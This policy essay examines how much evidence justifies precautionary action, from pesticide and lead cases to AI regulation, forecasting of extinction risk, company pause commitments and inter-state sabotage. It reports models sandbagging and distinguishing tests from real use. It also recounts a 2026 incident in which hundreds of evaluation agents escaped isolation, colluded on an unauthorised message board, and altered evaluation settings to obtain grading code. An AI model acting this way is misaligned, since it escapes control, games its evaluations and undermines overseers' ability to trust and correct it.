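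The EPA did not have proof that lead from cars had made any particular person ill. This was hard to show because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. The agency relied on several incomplete lines of evidence. Many city children already had high levels of lead in their blood, people absorbed some lead from the air they breathed, and children probably swallowed more in dust that had settled on the ground.

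In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's rules by five votes to four. The majority said that "endanger" doesn't mean harm must follow, since a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. It held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can count as much as a large chance of lesser harm. The agency could also draw conclusions from suspected relationships, imperfect data, and studies that were inconclusive individually but pointed the same way. It could not act on a hunch, because it had to give a rational explanation that a court could check.

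The court's formula is a legal version of inverse linkage. If the harm is ten times worse, a tenth of the probability amounts to the same danger. Unlike the break-even formula, it leaves out the cost of acting and the chance that the measure will work, so an agency can use it to establish that a danger exists without showing that a particular remedy is worthwhile. This omission mattered less in *Ethyl* because the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction through ordinary rulemaking, and refiners had years to adapt.

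A case from the year before shows that evidence can be enough to require a company to change its practices but not to shut it down immediately. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste that contained asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. In April 1974 a trial judge ordered the plant to close immediately, but within days a federal appeals court let it reopen. In 1975 the appeals court held that the company had to stop polluting the lake, even though nobody had shown that the fibres would probably make anyone ill. But because the danger was only potential, the court gave the company reasonable time to find a place for the waste on land.

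The Supreme Court's lead opinion in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces helps separate the size of a risk from the strength of the proof. It said that a one in a billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be significant. The safety agency had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but it did not have to show that any given worker would probably die.

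On that approach, the 0.5% risk in the halt case would easily be large enough. The harder task for the government would be showing that the risk was about that high. Years of tests on similar processes might do it, but a poll of experts probably would not. This is a sensible way to use a demanding standard of proof without ignoring unlikely catastrophes. But when nobody can estimate the risk reliably, a regulator may be unable to prove that it is significant until it is too late.

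### Emergency pesticide suspensions

Under the US pesticide statute, the EPA may suspend a pesticide to prevent an "imminent hazard" while it decides whether to cancel the product's licence. Such a hazard exists if continued use during that time would be likely to cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". This phrase covers risks to people and requires the agency to consider the pesticide's benefits. Normally the manufacturer can have a hearing before the suspension takes effect. The EPA may suspend first only if an emergency leaves no time for one.

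In 1972 the Washington appeals court held that a hazard could be imminent without being a crisis if there was a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation might take. The court described suspension as a preliminary assessment of evidence and probabilities, not a final answer to difficult scientific questions. In later cases it added that the EPA could rely on respectable scientific authority even if other respectable scientists disagreed. It also left the burden of proving safety on those who wanted to keep the product on the market.

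In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge in Michigan upheld an EPA order that suspended most uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T without a prior hearing. The test he set was whether harm was likely before a hearing could finish. The EPA had relied heavily on a study that linked spraying to miscarriages around Alsea, Oregon. The judge wrote that he would not have issued the order himself on that evidence, but his task was only to decide whether the EPA had acted arbitrarily. Critics later found serious flaws in the study, which shows that an emergency order can be lawful even when the evidence for it is weak.

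The evidence behind the 2024 suspension of DCPA was better. The EPA used the thyroid study in rats to calculate that pregnant women who handled the product could receive 4 to 20 times the exposure the agency considered safe for their babies. The feared effects included low birth weight and lasting damage to brain development. The existing labels allowed workers to enter treated fields after 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the fields could remain unsafe for 25 days or more. The EPA found no practical way to make continued use safe.

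The agency compared doses and inferred that serious harm was likely because many people's exposure was too high. It did not estimate the probability of any of these harms. Inferring harm from doses is reasonable for a chemical with a measured effect in animals, but regulators can't do the same for a technology with no equivalent of a dose.

The EPA's claim of urgency is more open to criticism. After receiving the thyroid study, the agency took two years to issue an order that it said could not wait for a hearing. It spent some of that time analysing the data, and holding hearings afterwards would have put more babies at risk. A regulator can fairly be criticised for being slow, but its slowness is a poor reason to leave people exposed to a danger. The manufacturer soon gave up its licences voluntarily, so no court reviewed the order.

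### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

The courts in these cases decided what governments were permitted to do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already *obliges* states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even without conclusive evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
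2. Many leading AI experts fear extinction, so AI poses a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", and a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
4. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and set up laws, licensing and supervision to reduce it.

In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state's duty of care applies even when evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous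 activities such as waste sites and reservoirs.

The first step is the easiest to challenge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber later found only a "trend" towards making it customary law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has since told states to apply precaution to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. But it was interpreting a treaty on the marine environment, and no comparable treaty covers extinction from AI.

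The right to life is a firmer basis, but its evidence threshold is disputed. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for dangers to society as a whole, which is fair because *Osman* concerned threats to particular people. But the Court's broader cases mostly involved familiar hazards. Engineers know that reservoirs can flood and waste tips can explode, even if they can't say when, whereas scientists still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all.

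One of the article's main examples is also weaker than it looks. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, to show that a threat to life need not be imminent. The Human Rights Committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away but found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It upheld their complaint on other grounds, including their right to their culture.

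The article also favours requiring AI developers to prove their products safe before selling them, because developers hold most of the information. It concedes that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. States can still impose that burden through their own laws, as the United States does for pesticides.

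The argument is most convincing as a case for a duty to investigate and supervise. These measures impose a small burden compared with a possible loss of life on a vast scale, so plausible evidence should be enough to require them. The argument is much less convincing as a case for a duty to halt AI development. Human rights courts usually let states choose how to protect life, and the right to life also supports medical uses of AI that a halt might delay. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is similarly cautious. It requires parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, but not to impose one. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take.

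### The tests compared

| Test | Probability required | Quality of evidence | Urgency | Burden of proof | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Necessity (Article 25)** | Close to certainty | Clear proof on the evidence available at the time | Imminent, or distant but inevitable | The state that broke its obligation | An international court, if one has jurisdiction |
| **EU emergency measures (Article 34)** | Evidently likely to pose a serious risk | New, reliable data and the fullest assessment possible | Required | The government imposing the ban | National courts, until the EU decides |
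| **EU precaution in food law (Article 7)** | A possibility of harm | An assessment that leaves scientific uncertainty | Not required | The authority must identify the possible harm | Within a reasonable time |
| ***Ethyl*** | Lower for more severe harms | Incomplete data with a rational explanation | Not required | The agency must justify its rule | A court checks the agency's reasoning |
| **US emergency pesticide suspension** | Substantial likelihood of serious harm | Respectable scientific support, even if disputed | Harm likely before a hearing could finish | The agency must justify the order; the manufacturer must then prove safety | Immediate court review and a fast hearing |
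| **Proposed duty to regulate AI** | A plausible threat | Conclusive evidence unnecessary | Not required | Unsettled | Human rights courts and committees |

These tests would give different results in the halt case. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe would fail the necessity test, and it would probably fail the EU's test for authorised products. It would pass the EU's general precautionary test if the experts had assessed the available information properly. Under *Ethyl*, 10 million possible deaths could make up for the low probability. The result under the pesticide test is harder to predict, because 0.5% is not a "substantial likelihood" in ordinary English, but US courts also tell the EPA to weigh how serious the harm would be.

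The amount of evidence required can also reasonably depend on how quickly a decision can be reviewed. The International Court of Justice ruled eight years after Hungary stopped work, too late to correct a mistaken halt cheaply. A US pesticide manufacturer can go to court immediately and demand a prompt hearing at which the EPA must produce its evidence. If a wrongly halted firm can get the order lifted within weeks, a false alarm does less harm, so the government can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

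## Evidence and emergency action on advanced AI

The EPA could measure doses of DCPA, but regulators have no equivalent measurement for the danger that advanced AI might kill millions of people. Governments disagree about how long to wait for better evidence. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose systems, which can write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own.

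*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The report does not resolve this dilemma and makes no policy recommendations.

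Advanced AI is hard to assess, partly because developers can't reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, and their best systems are often unreleased. Tests are becoming less informative because models have got better at distinguishing them from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. This matters for any evidence threshold. In the halt case, a test that missed half of real dangers couldn't justify letting the process start. A good test could become that weak if a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

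Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several worries had been purely theoretical until the past year, when some leading models showed early signs of deception and cheating. Such findings make the feared mechanisms more plausible, but they don't show how often those mechanisms would lead to a catastrophe.

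### Should governments wait for stronger evidence?

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Many politicians and researchers have made similar appeals. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues, however, that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing.

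They argue that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure. Researchers can count a chatbot's openly offensive remarks, but they can't easily measure its effects on society. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the behaviour but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers that might later come up in court. If regulators act only on published evidence, they reward companies for withholding it.

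Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They note that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't list. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The historical comparison is also selective, because tobacco is now known to be dangerous, and a company with a harmless product would ask for more evidence too.

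Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on the difference between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence and usually cost much less. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and written procedures for shutting a system down.

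This seems right, and it follows the same logic as testing before a halt. The argument gives governments a way to find out sooner whether they have reached the threshold for a halt, but it doesn't lower that threshold, because a halt is a substantive measure.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) defends early intervention. In a complex system, where many parts interact and failures spread, the case for strong action can weaken over time even as the evidence improves. Closing borders may contain an epidemic at the start but achieves little once the disease is widespread, however strong the evidence is by then. A similar problem arises with AI models that anyone can download, because a government can't recall the copies. But the epidemic comparison assumes the threat is real, and a government also has to account for false alarms.

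### How likely is extinction from AI?

The most careful attempt to estimate the risk is still a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections. They spent months trying to persuade one another. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

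| | Lower quarter (25th percentile) | Median | Upper quarter (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

In a larger survey by AI Impacts in 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Some specialists regard extinction as the default result of building AI that far surpasses people. The tournament and survey figures all predate the incidents of 2026.

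The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay on these estimates, think that governments shouldn't use them at all. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here:

1. *Induction* works from the record of similar events, as car insurers do. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI.
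2. *Deduction* works from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and how governments will respond.
3. *Subjective judgement* relies on the forecaster's track record. Success at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

They add that track records provide very little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they never give a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

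Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the first rule, and roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. So a habit of exaggerating small risks could in principle be detected. But a forecaster who passed that test on floods and bank failures might still judge AI risks poorly, so the lack of similar past events remains a serious problem.

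Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. That concern is fair, but their claim that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the top of their range is less convincing. Under the rule they discuss, a forecaster who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right does best by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This is close to the top of the range, but it is also the correct figure for calculating expected losses.

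How much the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters matters depends on the policy. Suppose a restriction on AI would reduce the probability of extinction by a hundredth of its value, but would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the restriction would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if the probability of extinction without it were above 1.25%. The experts' median estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it. For a reporting rule with the same benefit and a hundredth as many deaths, the threshold would be 0.0125%, well below both medians. But if both medians were a thousand times too high, even the reporting rule would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented.

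Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They think that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an unexplained number can't persuade the people a policy would burden. They are right that a minister owes the public reasons. But a government that lets development continue is also relying on a judgement about the risk, and people who would bear the consequences could reasonably reject that judgement too. The estimates are too poor for anyone to choose between 0.4% and 3%, but they do show that most well-informed people who have argued about the danger for months don't regard it as negligible.

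Peer-reviewed research hasn't settled how dangerous advanced AI is. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They also found that the papers seldom considered the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. Their search dates from September 2024 and leaves out blogs, books and commentaries, where much of this debate takes place. The weaknesses they found are a good reason to distrust the numbers in these papers, but they aren't evidence that the danger is small.

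Instead of restricting AI, Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, which means strengthening society's many defences so that it can withstand attacks and accidents, whether or not AI causes them. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says reducing uncertainty should be a leading aim of policy and warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A May 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, criticises attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands for depending on a single point of control. In passages quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, it objects that extraordinary interventions respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, restrict people who aren't directly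 responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government.

They would therefore want demonstrated harm, or at least an explanation that a sceptic could check, before accepting an emergency halt. They don't entirely rule one out, since they warn that governments which neglect resilience may have to take extraordinary action later. Resilience is valuable under almost any estimate of the risk, but it offers less protection against a catastrophe that might overwhelm every defence at once. Under their standard, a government facing such a danger might have to wait for evidence that would come only from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

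### Thresholds fixed in advance

Many AI companies have tried to avoid this argument by deciding beforehand what evidence would make them act. Under an *if-then commitment*, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises a particular response if a model has it. For example, Anthropic promised to add security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some companies also set a lower alert level, so that they have time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold for action.

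The commitments don't require anyone to predict when a model will become dangerous, and they are meant to settle who will act, and how, before a crisis begins. A rule is easier to agree on when nobody knows whose product it will stop. Once a company has spent a fortune on a model and is about to release it, its managers have a strong incentive to find the evidence of danger unconvincing.

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks of this kind. As Bengio and colleagues listed them in February 2026, some went as far as a halt:

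| Company | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A model could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| **Meta** | "High" risk | Don't release the model |
| **Meta** | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| **Anthropic** | A substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse | Stronger security, stronger controls on use, or both |

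The frameworks have had some effect. In 2025, several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they couldn't rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. This was a sensible burden of proof, since it meant protecting people when there was doubt about a model. It was also much less disruptive than stopping work.

Critics complain that words such as "meaningfully" and "unprecedented" in AI companies' safety frameworks leave it unclear when a company should act. A model might raise a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to two in a million, or from 1% to 10%, and a company could argue about whether either increase was meaningful. Aviation and nuclear regulators often use numerical limits on risk, but these frameworks typically don't. Most companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, and there are no standard outside audits.

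In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that thresholds are meant to prevent arguments but can also cause them. People may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that disagreement can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. Companies have also published substantially different thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues still think if-then commitments are useful, but want governments to make them consistent, check them and enforce them.

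Commitments to pause have proved the weakest. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and the organisers of a critical public statement cited that decision in November when they called the company unsafe. A company that pauses alone faces the same problem as the government in the halt case, because careless rivals can continue. That is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause, but anyone could have raised it when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment doesn't settle in advance whether to pause if the company can withdraw it as the threshold approaches.

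### Modelling the risk and preparing for a crisis

More precise thresholds would require a better way to measure risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no agreement on what the state of the art is.

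Nuclear engineers have modelled accidents since the 1970s by breaking them into steps. They estimate the chance that a pump fails, then the chance that the backup also fails, and combine the results. The method works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Nobody can do this reliably for AI systems that perform thousands of different tasks in settings their developers didn't foresee.

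Small disagreements also grow when modellers multiply the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and experts put the chance of each, given the ones before it, between 10% and 30%. Estimates of the overall risk could then range from 0.001% to 0.24%, a more than 200-fold difference. In the halt case, that range would include the break-even probability.

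Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches. One builds detailed scenarios and estimates the risk of each. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others. A network can reflect that an attacker who succeeds at a difficult first step is probably skilled enough for the second, and modellers can update it when new test results arrive. But experts still have to supply the probabilities, which they find hard to do well. For now, the main benefit may be that officials can see which step they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

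Mengesha and colleagues take an approach that doesn't need probabilities. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Even a correct prediction may not help much. Pandemic flu was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms.

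The researchers therefore start with a varied set of possible crises and ask what a government would need in each. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for instance, officials would have to know who would detect it, which agency was responsible and what legal power they could use to shut it down. In a pilot study, they rated government capabilities against scenarios involving biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The ranking is tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

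Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar proposal at the international level in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes advanced AI is likely to kill everyone unless the world changes course. They want countries to build, and eventually use, an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. People who think the danger is much smaller could still support building the switch, because that requires giving up less than halting development does. But building it doesn't settle how much evidence would justify using it, and governments may use it badly.

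### The 2026 break-in and OpenAI's two pauses

Some unusually direct evidence came in July 2026 from OpenAI's own agents, AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed the evaluation's settings and obtained its private grading code.

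The evaluation group METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The company then paused some of its work twice:

| | August pause | September pause |
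|---|---|---|
| **What had happened** | The July break-in and the intrusion into OpenAI's research computers | A research model had also gained limited internet access |
| **Who decided** | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **What stopped** | Some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| **How long it lasted** | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |

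OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current controls. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. Staff must make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

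The agents did break into another company, so this wasn't a false alarm in the ordinary sense. The evidence showed that OpenAI's isolation had failed and that large numbers of agents could work together against its rules. That was enough to justify stopping work that depended on the isolation until engineers had repaired it. The evidence didn't show that the agents wanted to harm people, or how likely a later system would be to kill millions, and a worldwide halt would need evidence on those points.

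The July evidence probably justified a broader pause in August than the one OpenAI chose. Stopping for two weeks does relatively little harm, and the company had just learned that its agents could get past barriers it had relied on. The September failure doesn't prove this, since OpenAI couldn't have known in August that it would happen. California's lawsuit against the company, filed on 16 November, concerns what OpenAI could have foreseen before July, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

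Incidents prompted these pauses, whereas the if-then frameworks had relied mainly on tests of what a model could do. This suggests adding incidents to the frameworks as triggers, because it is easier to establish that an agent has entered a computer it was told to stay out of than that a model's help to novices has become "meaningful". However, such a trigger is only useful if the first incident is survivable. OpenAI also chose when to resume. A company that halts itself decides what evidence is good enough to lift the halt, while its competitors carry on and its costs mount.

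If staff can reliably stop an AI system in seconds, they can keep watching it and gather more evidence before they act. This holds only while the system can't interfere with the shutdown switch and the people in charge notice the danger in time.

### Should the government be able to block a model?

The US government already restricts some models, but it has no settled test for how much evidence a restriction requires. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials had time to assess its capabilities. The public release followed within weeks, on 9 July. The temporary limit on access was a milder precaution than the June order that led Anthropic to disable two models.

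By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for more formal powers, which Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
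| **Status** | A revised House proposal from Lori Trahan; not law | A Senate proposal from Adam Schiff; not law | A discussion draft with one Republican backer; not law |
| **Main difference** | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve an advanced model before release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| **If the regulator does nothing** | The developer may release the model | The model stays unreleased | The developer may release the model |

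The last row matters most for the burden of proof. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission to release a model, so the regulator could withhold permission if the evidence was unclear. Transformer attributes this requirement only to Schiff's proposal, which suggests that under the other two the government would have to justify stopping a release. The SAFE AI Act would make that justification easier by giving evaluators access to evidence that companies now control. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

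All three proposals depend on a finding that a model is dangerous, but "dangerous" can be defined by very different thresholds. It could mean that the model will probably cause a catastrophe, which would rule out most action against unprecedented risks. Or a small chance of enormous harm could be enough, as in the *Ethyl* case. Without a minimum standard of evidence, the second test might allow officials to block almost any powerful model.

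The proposals are poorly suited to an emergency in the near future. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and it would normally need President Trump's signature to become law.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence includes warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

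Such warnings deserve some weight, because executives know their products well and have commercial reasons to play down the risks. But executives who issue warnings are stating their beliefs, and they can also be advertising their products' power. A court would learn more from the tests and incident reports behind the warnings, which the companies may have to disclose if the case goes ahead.

Litigation faces other obstacles. The plaintiffs bear the burden of proof, which a licensing law could place on developers instead. California's main statute on unfair competition generally allows private parties to sue only if they have lost money or property, so it suits past harms better than feared ones. Even a successful suit would bind only these companies, and foreign developers could continue.

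### Sabotage between states

If a foreign government won't stop a dangerous project, its rivals might try to stop it by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to happen in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, threatens other states. It may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone may die if it loses control.

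Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, or threaten to. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. They think the threat would discourage reckless projects without a treaty, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because no state could trust the others to observe it.

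This proposal sets a very low evidence threshold, if any. A state can expect an attack on its AI project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This predicts how states will behave, but as a rule for when they may attack, it would make permission depend on what a government believes, so the most frightened government would decide for everyone. A defensible rule would require good evidence that the project was close to a dangerous capability, that its safeguards were inadequate, and that an attack would prevent more harm than it caused.

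Hendrycks and colleagues would also like governments to tolerate no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of losing control of AI, a limit attributed to Compton. This threshold is attractive as a reason for caution at home, but it would be alarming as a trigger for sabotage. No safety argument about advanced AI could currently show that the risk was so low, so every leading project in the world, including the attacker's own, would be a legitimate target.

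Mistakes would be common even with fairly good intelligence. If two of 100 large AI projects were dangerous, and spies identified 90% of dangerous projects but also accused 5% of harmless ones, they would accuse an average of 1.8 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks would then hit harmless projects. A false alarm causes 10,000 deaths in the halt case, but here it might start a war between nuclear powers. If that war were likely enough, sabotage would increase the expected loss even when the project was dangerous.

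A state could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. Training an advanced model is unpredictable and sometimes goes wrong without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this would help conceal an attack, but a government expecting sabotage might also blame a rival for such a failure and retaliate.

To reduce these dangers, they propose that states agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a project complied, without revealing its secrets. Barnett and Scher doubt that the stand-off would last, because it is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Both conditions could disappear if developers came to need fewer specialised chips. Security would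 also have to keep out terrorists without keeping out rival governments.

Inspections are the best part of the proposal, but they weaken the case for the rest of it. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. If inspectors could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one well enough to justify an attack, they could probably also tell whether a country was complying with a moratorium.
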